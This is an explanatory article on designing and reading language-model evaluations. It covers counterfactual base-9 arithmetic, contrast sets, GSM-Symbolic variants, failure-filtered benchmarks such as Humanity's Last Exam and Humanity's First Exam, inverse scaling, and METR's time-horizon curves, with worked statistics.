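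Matched versions of a task for language models often differ in how familiar they are, because a model that has only memorised common cases should fail on a version with an unusual rule.

### Addition in base 10 and base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess, and called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten.

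To add 27 + 35 in base 10, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63. The method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that had only memorised base-10 sums would answer 62 both times.

Wu and colleagues gave four models 1,000 sums in each base. Every base-9 sum they chose had a different answer in base 10, so a model could not succeed by ignoring the instruction to use base 9. The table shows the models' results when asked to think step by step, and their results on a control test of whether they understood base 9.

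| Model | Base-10 sums | Base-9 sums | Control test in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0% | 9.8% | 77.0% |
| Claude | 98.7% | 0.9% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2% | 0.6% | 53.5% |

The selection of sums created a second, small difference between the versions. Every base-9 sum in the test involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This difference cannot explain GPT-4's drop in accuracy, because GPT-4 got almost every base-10 sum right, including those with carries.

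### Checking that the model understood the rule

A model might fail base-9 sums because it did not understand the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues checked for this by describing the base in the same words and asking an easier question, such as which number comes after 18. The answer is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10.

Half of the 200 control questions used numbers ending in the highest digit, like 18. The other half used numbers ending in 0, for which the next number is the same in both bases. A model that ignored the rule would therefore score 50%, and Claude and PaLM-2 scored close to that. Their near-zero results on the sums are weak evidence about their ability to add in base 9, since they may have been working in base 10.

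GPT-4 made 20 errors on the control test. Even if all 20 were on numbers ending in 8, it got 80% of those numbers right. If it had misread the base equally often in the sums, and otherwise added as well as it did in base 10, it would have scored about 79% instead of 38.6%. Misunderstanding the instruction therefore probably accounts for only part of the drop. The control is not perfect, because a model might follow a rule for one step and lose track of it over several.

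The gap between GPT-4's base-10 and base-9 addition scores shrank from about 60 percentage points to 11.5 when Wu and colleagues showed it 16 worked examples. Its base-9 score rose to 48.1% with one example, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with 16, compared with 99.9% in base 10 with 16. Its first score was therefore a large underestimate of its ability to add in base 9. The improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, and Wu and colleagues doubted that more would close the gap completely.

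### Common and uncommon versions

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Without worked examples, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. A person who had learned both bases would presumably find them about equally hard. The gap suggests that how often a version appears in a model's training data matters more than how closely that version resembles the usual one.

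*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) treats language models as next-word predictors and argues that their training task, training data and design all shape what they do well. One of its tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving each letter two places would require the same method, but if that cipher is rarer in the training data, then on this view a model should do worse on it. The paper also calls it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

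Unfamiliar rules lowered GPT-4's performance much more on some of Wu and colleagues' tasks than on others. When they changed the word order of English sentences, its accuracy at finding the main subject and verb fell only from 76% to 66–70%. When they told it to number the items in a Python list from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Wu and colleagues concluded that models combine reasoning with recall, and can have some general ability while still depending heavily on familiar conditions.

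### Contrast sets

An older design uses small edits that change the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit questions from ten existing language datasets. A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original question. An edit that reverses the meaning of a film review, for example, may expose a model that has learned the shortcut of judging reviews by a few telltale words.

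One of their tests shows how precisely a matched pair can identify a fault. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A program that analyses grammar has to read the rest of the phrase to tell the difference. The program they tested scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, but it got both the original and the edited sentence right in only 17.3% of pairs. It seemed to choose based on the words before the phrase and hardly ever changed its choice when the phrase changed.

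The best models of the time did worse on the edited questions in every dataset:

- BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% when judging whether film reviews were positive.
- LXMERT fell from 76.4% to 61.1% when judging whether a sentence described two pictures correctly.
- MTMSN's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on reading questions that required arithmetic.

Gardner and colleagues also reported consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every edit correctly. Consistency is stricter than accuracy because a shortcut that works for one version usually fails for another. LXMERT's consistency was 30.1%. They warned that a contrast set, like other test sets, cannot prove that a model has the ability being tested. They wrote the edits without consulting a model's answers, to avoid biasing the sets towards one system's weaknesses.

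### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made versions that were longer or included a detail that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. One such problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five from the total.

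They tested 25 models, including these five:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers only weakly support such a broad claim, because GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose. The results for irrelevant details are stronger evidence of a weakness, since adding these details lowered even o1-preview's score by 15 points compared with changing only the names and numbers. The questions with extra clauses are harder and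 need more steps, so a lower score on them could have many explanations.

### Counting the questions that changed

Comparing two average scores wastes much of the information in a matched design. An evaluator can learn more by counting how many questions the model passed in only one version, and in which direction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in an original and a changed version:

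| | Passed changed version | Failed changed version |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed original** | 76 | 10 |
| **Failed original** | 2 | 12 |

The model scored 86% on the original questions and 78% on the changed versions. It had the same result on both versions of 88 questions, so only the other 12 help show which version is harder for it. Of those 12, it answered ten correctly only in the original version and two only in the changed version.

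McNemar's test calculates how likely such a split would be if the change made no difference. Each of the 12 questions would then be equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, is about 3.9%. For larger samples, evaluators can use the formula (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts. Here it gives 64/12, or 5.33, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level, but with only 12 questions the exact calculation is safer than the formula.

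The two averages alone might not show this. If the evaluator had treated the versions as unrelated sets of 100 questions, a difference of eight points would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The same averages could come from a model that passed 18 questions only in the original version and ten only in the changed one, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Counting both kinds of question matters because a model whose answers vary from run to run will pass some questions in only one version, even if the change has no effect.

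McNemar's test requires each question to have its own partner. Wu and colleagues drew separate sums for each base, so the test does not apply to their results. However, a 60-point gap over 1,000 sums is so large that a test is hardly necessary. An evaluator could pair the sums by using the same digits in both bases.

GSM-Symbolic has a different complication, because each original question has 50 variants. A model that cannot handle one question may fail all 50, so they are not 50 independent results. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that gives each question its own level of difficulty. Only eight models, considered individually, showed a statistically significant difference when the names and numbers changed. The other 12 may still have had small drops, which 100 original questions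 are too few to detect reliably. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that their results would not be significant under a different test proposed by other researchers.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

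### When the changed version is harder for people too

The main objection to matched versions is that the change may make the task harder for anyone. Most people would also add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no objective way to make two versions equally difficult. They reply that people might do worse under time pressure but would probably manage with enough time to think. Testing that hypothesis would require giving people the same sums.

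Gardner and colleagues made this kind of comparison on four of their datasets. Researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and an edited version of each. On film reviews, their score fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so added difficulty explains very little of the model's drop. On questions about who or what a passage refers to, the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop might reflect harder questions. The researchers were specialists in language processing, and ordinary readers might have found the edits harder.

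Human answers can also reveal a badly worded question. One GSM-Symbolic problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might think the question is about the food left over. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found problems that a model failed in the same way with all three methods, and suggested giving them to people to see whether the model or the wording was at fault.

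An added demand can also hide an ability that the model has. Hu and Frank found this with grammar tests in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). If extra demands lower scores more for small models than for large ones, a small model could score much lower than a large one that knows grammar equally well.

Długosz and colleagues found a possible example in Llama 3 8B, which often gave no answer when asked to solve maths problems in an unfamiliar format, perhaps because it could not manage the format and the problem together. Another small model, phi-2, did significantly worse on the new questions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculation. Its weakness was probably arithmetic, since it could still work out which calculation the problem required.

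### Results on newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested only open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their results suggest that some gaps have narrowed while others remain.

Stronger models now seem to cope well with superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways. Changes in wording and format had little effect on the stronger models, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting context. However, a stable model can still be inaccurate, because it can give the same wrong answer to every version.

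Larger changes still reduce accuracy. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of school maths problems as well as their names and numbers. It reports average drops of about 1% to 14%, with the largest when several kinds of change were combined. The averages cover o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 alongside models without extended reasoning, so they do not show how much of the gap remains for reasoning models. Changing a problem's meaning can also change its difficulty, which makes the drop weaker evidence of memorisation.

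*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found a much larger gap in reasoning models on questions about computer programs. In one version, the model has to predict what a program will do after a change. In the other, it must first work out a hidden fact from what the program did before. For example, a program adds a secret number to its input and turns 4 into 9. To predict what the program would have returned for 6, the model has to infer that the secret number is 5. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were almost perfect on the first version but scored below half on the second.

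"Counterfactual" means something different here than in Wu and colleagues' work. Base-9 addition keeps the method and changes a familiar rule, while the program questions add an inference step. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the models rely on memorised patterns, and people would probably find the second version harder too. Testing people on both versions would show how much of the gap comes from the extra step, and giving models the secret number would show whether they fail at inferring it or at using it.

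## Task sets built from what models get wrong

Failure filtering keeps only the candidate tasks that chosen models get wrong. Unlike matched versions, it doesn't require an evaluator to guess which feature of a task will cause trouble. It is a quick way to build a hard test, but its scores are easy to misread because the tasks were selected using the models' mistakes.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

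Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* invited experts in every field to help build the world's hardest public AI benchmark and offered $500,000 in prizes.

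Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. The organisers describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026):

1. An expert wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and a full solution.
2. Leading models tried it. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer survived only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, since a model might have guessed.
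3. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded the surviving questions and suggested improvements.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that stumped the models. The first round of review left about 6,000 candidates. The 2,500 public questions came from these, as did a private set that the organisers keep to check whether models have been trained on the public ones.

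Before the filter ran, contributors were already looking for questions that models would get wrong. In *Humanity's last exam*, the mathematician behind cesaregardito recalls that models coped much better with hard but popular topics than with less common ones. The models finally failed on questions from modular representation theory, an obscure branch of algebra. The original pool of questions, like the final exam, was therefore not a fair sample of expert knowledge.

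### The scores at launch and since

The organisers' paper gives these scores:

| Model | Score | Used in the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | No |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |

The filter is why the first results looked so different from those on other tests, as the University of Sydney (2026) explained. It can even push a model's score below chance. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a program that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score up to about 4.8%. Three of the four models used in the filter scored less than that, probably because they often repeated the wrong answers that had led to the questions being accepted.

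Scores have since risen quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in February 2026. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* ranks models that cannot read images. It uses only the text-only questions, which make up 87% of the exam, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the whole exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists the original exam as "legacy" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

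### What a retest reveals

Suppose an evaluator filters 1,000 questions with a single attempt by one model, then tests the same model again on the questions that remain. The result depends on how the model's successes are spread:

| How the model answers | Correct at first | Questions kept | Correct on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every question | 300 | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| 50% chance on half, 10% on the other half | 300 | 700 | 170 (24%) |
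| Always knows 300, never knows the rest | 300 | 700 | 0 (0%) |
| Always knows 950, never knows the rest | 950 | 50 | 0 (0%) |

The filter removes the 300 questions that the first model happened to get right, but only luck distinguished them from the other 700, so the model still has a 30% chance on each question that remains. If a stricter filter kept only the questions that the model missed ten times in a row, about 28 would remain, and the model would still score about 30% on them.

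If a task set keeps only the questions a model failed on one attempt, the model's expected score on a retest is m − v/(1 − m), where m is its average chance of success across the original pool and v is the variance of that chance across questions. If the chance is the same for every question, v is zero and filtering doesn't change the expected score. The expected retest score falls as the pool divides more sharply into questions the model always gets right and questions it always gets wrong.

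A retest therefore measures how repeatable the failures were. A high score means many of them happened by chance, and a score near zero means the model fails these questions consistently. Neither result shows how much of the original pool the model could answer. The last two models in the table both score zero, although one could answer 30% of the pool and the other 95%.

HLE's launch scores have the same limitation. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on questions that it and other leading models had mostly just failed, so its score does not measure what share of expert-level questions in mathematics or chemistry it could answer. The organisers attribute the scores above zero partly to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

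A filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 30% of a pool of questions correctly, and their correct answers are statistically independent. If the evaluator removes the questions the first model gets right, the first model will score zero on the rest and the second will score about 30%, although they are equally good. This could make any model that came after o1 look like a bigger advance than it was.

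The bias is probably small for HLE. DeepSeek R1 came out at about the same time as the exam and was not used to filter the questions, yet it scored only half a point more than o1. Claude 4 Sonnet, released later, scored slightly less. A question was included only if several models got it wrong, so the included questions tended to be hard for that whole generation of models. Most of the rise in scores since then therefore probably reflects better models, although developers have had access to the public questions since January 2025.

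### Overconfidence and wrong answer keys

The organisers also asked each model how confident it was in its answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. On HLE, GPT-4o's calibration error was 89% and o1's was 83%. The organisers concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond their ability.

That conclusion may be right, but the filter exaggerates the evidence for it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. The filter removes those 800 and keeps the 200 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it will get all 200 wrong with 80% confidence. GPT-5, which was not used to filter the questions, had a lower error of 50%. But it is also a better model, so the difference does not show how much of the original error came from the filter.

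Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, and the question will stay in the set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models solve 70% of the other 950. The filter will keep 285 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about 15%.

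HLE's reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. After launch, the organisers offered rewards to people who found errors. In their audits, students from leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions, and the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the disputed answers may be right, since several questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. But if all 15.4% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

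### Everyday questions that models still miss

HLE excluded questions that ordinary people could easily answer, even if every model got them wrong. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), a contributor describes a question their son suggested, which asked for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 3 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³, or 108. Every model failed on some fairly small numbers, but the judges ruled the question too simple.

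Google DeepMind released a benchmark of simple questions on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 text and image questions, which cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following instructions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, is also designed around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems.

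Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They ran each question four times on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

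This filter is much looser than HLE's. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one mistake in the 20 attempts. By contrast, if each of six models had a 30% chance of correctly answering an HLE question with an exact answer, the question would pass the filter only about 12% of the time. Both figures assume the attempts are independent. A model can therefore score very highly on Humanity's First Exam even though every question was answered incorrectly at least once during selection.

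The main measure is consistency. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly across repeated attempts, so a small error rate makes it fail many families. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time.

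Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they succeeded at least once in every family when given four tries. They were consistently right on an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies the highest scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In the report's main comparison of 12 models, the lowest score was 18.6%, although all 12 got at least 98.5% of families when one success was enough.

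A model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same family of tasks has some of the ability it needs but does not use it reliably. This unreliability matters most when a model has to complete many steps without help. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time, if any mistake spoiled the result.

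About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, mostly misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these failures than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly for how absurd a failure would look, and 58% of them include an image, so the results show that models still misread simple pictures but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

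Google also opened a three-week contest on Kaggle, its data-science platform, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives a deadline of 15 December and reports that leading models had improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months. The prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

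The two exams give different evidence about where a model's abilities end. At launch, almost everyone expected GPT-4o to fail any given HLE question, so one more failure carried only about 0.04 bits of surprise. A failure on an everyday question that a model has a 97% chance of getting right carries about five bits. HLE is more useful for finding out when models begin to answer questions that only specialists could answer before, while Humanity's First Exam is more useful for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised with a simple job.

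### The Inverse Scaling Prize

An earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, asked for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. A group of researchers launched it in June 2022 with a prize pool of $250,000. Entrants could try their tasks on publicly available models. The organisers then also ran the entries on other companies' private models, which made it less likely that a winning pattern was a coincidence in the models the entrant had used.

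Eleven tasks won third prizes, and no entry won a first or second prize. In one winning task, the model had to finish a well-known phrase with an unusual word, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder", because they had memorised the phrase better. In another, the model had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. Larger models tended to go by whether the person had won, even when the odds had been terrible.

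In their 2023 paper *Inverse Scaling*, Ian McKenzie and colleagues suggested four reasons why larger models can do worse on some tasks. Larger models may repeat a memorised phrase instead of following an instruction, or imitate undesirable patterns in their training data more closely. They may also solve an easier task contained in the real one, or learn the wrong pattern from worked examples that are correct but misleading.

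*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, a late 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as the biggest model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but on six it fell and then recovered in the largest model, and on one it rose throughout. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on the betting task.

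Wei and colleagues suggested that a medium-sized model may be just good enough to solve an easier task hidden in the real one, while a larger model can distinguish the two. The contest had found real weaknesses, but the trend across the models of 2022 was a poor forecast for later ones. An evaluator who extended that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

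Samuel Bowman, one of the contest's organisers, had already argued in a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, that researchers trying to counter hype about language technology had often made false or misleading claims about its limits.

One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test and found that the systems of the day did far worse. Later systems did much better, but researchers continued to cite the experiment as if it described current technology. Bowman also worried about test sets built by searching for a system's mistakes. Choosing questions this way almost guarantees that the system will score badly, and a reader who does not know how they were chosen may conclude that it can hardly do the task at all.

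Bowman thought underclaiming caused practical problems. Researchers lose credibility when the public sees a system do what they said it could not, and people may then ignore their warnings about present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. Understating progress also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. HLE's history supports this last point, since anyone who took the launch scores as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong within two years.

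Bowman and George Dahl had raised a related objection to filtering in 2021. A later model can score well on a filtered set by making fewer mistakes than the filter model or by making different ones, so a leaderboard built on such a set may reward developers for models that are different but no better.

Collecting failures is still useful. One repeatable mistake disproves the claim that a system always gets a task right. Random testing can miss such a mistake, as with the program that failed only on one hidden run of inputs, but someone with a hint about where to look might find it quickly. Developers can also study a collection of failures for common causes, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and run later models on it to see which weaknesses remain. Companies have more reason to publicise successes than to look for embarrassing mistakes.

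Bowman was involved in the Inverse Scaling Prize, which suggests he objected to careless conclusions from failures, not to collecting them. Evaluators can prevent many of these conclusions by publishing which models they used to filter tasks, when they ran them, and how many tasks each model passed. Without the number passed, readers cannot tell whether a set of 200 failures came from 10,000 everyday questions (a 2% failure rate) or from 250 (80%).

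## Scales of graded difficulty

To draw a success curve, an evaluator needs tasks from the whole range of difficulty, including the easy ones that a failure filter would remove.

### From two points to a curve

Evaluators often describe the success curve with the logistic model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Ability is the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time, so ability and difficulty share one scale. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success falls around that level. If a is 1, the system has a 73% chance on a task one level below its ability and a 27% chance on a task one level above. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the boundary between success and failure is much narrower.

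An evaluator can fit the curve by hand from two points. Suppose a system passes nine of ten runs at difficulty 2 and two of ten at difficulty 5. The evaluator first converts each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The log-odds are 2.2 for nine in ten and −1.4 for two in ten. They fall by 3.6 over three levels, so a is about 1.2. The line reaches zero, which is an even chance of success, about 1.8 levels above difficulty 2, so the system's ability is about 3.8.

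The estimate is rough, since one more failure on the easy runs would have lowered it to 3.5. Two points also cannot show whether the logistic model is right, because an evaluator can draw a logistic curve exactly through both. Runs at a third difficulty level can test the model. This curve predicts a success rate of about 45% at difficulty 4, so five passes in ten would fit well. Nine or more would happen less than 1% of the time if the curve were correct, and after such a result the evaluator would suspect the difficulty ratings or try a curve of another shape.

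If the system passes all the easy runs and fails all the hard ones, the log-odds are infinite and the calculation breaks down. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical drop, which fits equally well anywhere between the two difficulty levels. A paired-task design that turns out exactly as forecast therefore shows that the boundary lies between the two levels, but not where.

### Which tasks locate the boundary best

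Fisher information measures how much one result helps to estimate an ability. In the logistic model, it equals a² × p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success on the task.

| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match 100 at an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The same figures apply to hard tasks with a 20%, 10% or 1% chance of success. The figures vary with the chance of success because the curve is steepest in the middle. If a is 1 and a new version of the system is half a level stronger, its success rate rises from 50% to 62% on an even-chance task, but only from 99% to 99.4% on a very easy one. Detecting the second change would take thousands of runs.

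The evaluator does not know in advance which tasks the system has an even chance of completing, and has to find them. Two tasks far apart in difficulty are a good start. The next task can be halfway between them, and each later task can be at the difficulty where the system is currently estimated to have an even chance of success.

An evaluator also needs tasks away from the boundary, because results from one level of difficulty can't be used to estimate the slope. If runs are split equally between two levels, the most efficient way to estimate ability and slope together is to use the levels at which the system passes about 82% and about 18% of the time. A pair of tasks with forecasts of 80% and 20% is therefore close to ideal for fitting a curve, if the forecasts are right and the evaluator runs each task many times.

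Tasks with an almost certain result are still useful for checking the test and the difficulty scale, but an unexpected failure on one of them can distort the fitted curve. Standard fitting methods add a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each failure, where p is the curve's predicted probability of success. The penalty is 0.7 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. The fitting method reduces the large penalty by flattening the whole curve, which moves the estimated boundary even though the failed task is far from it.

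### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work without human help. METR's regularly updated web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

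The current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to finish them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. The professionals start each task without prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

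Each agent usually makes six or eight attempts at each task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the logistic model with new names, where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time, and records how much the horizon varies.

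### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 would give an 80% horizon of three hours, and a slope of 0.6 would give 71 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon to someone who needs reliable work.

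The same formula with a slope of 0.6 puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks to measure them, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

The curve also does not show differences among tasks of similar length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in all six runs, failed another third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of passing each task, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. Length therefore explains only part of what made a task hard for GPT-5. The precision of the horizon estimate depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has, so repeating the same tasks would do little to improve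 it.

### Why recent estimates are unstable

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in METR's March 2026 analysis. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper limit. A strong model passes most of its tasks, and only tasks near or above its horizon could rule out a much higher value.

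METR tested how much its estimates depend on its own choices. The table shows the effect of each on 50% horizons.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in the fitting method, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
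| Count every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% plausible |

The effects overlap, so they can't be added. METR's published figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the first correction, and most of the other changes would leave the estimate inside its wide interval.

A few tasks can shift a model's measured time horizon. Without the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to seven hours 11 minutes, and almost all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The new model may be very good at problems of this kind, which make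 up a large part of the longest tasks on the scale.

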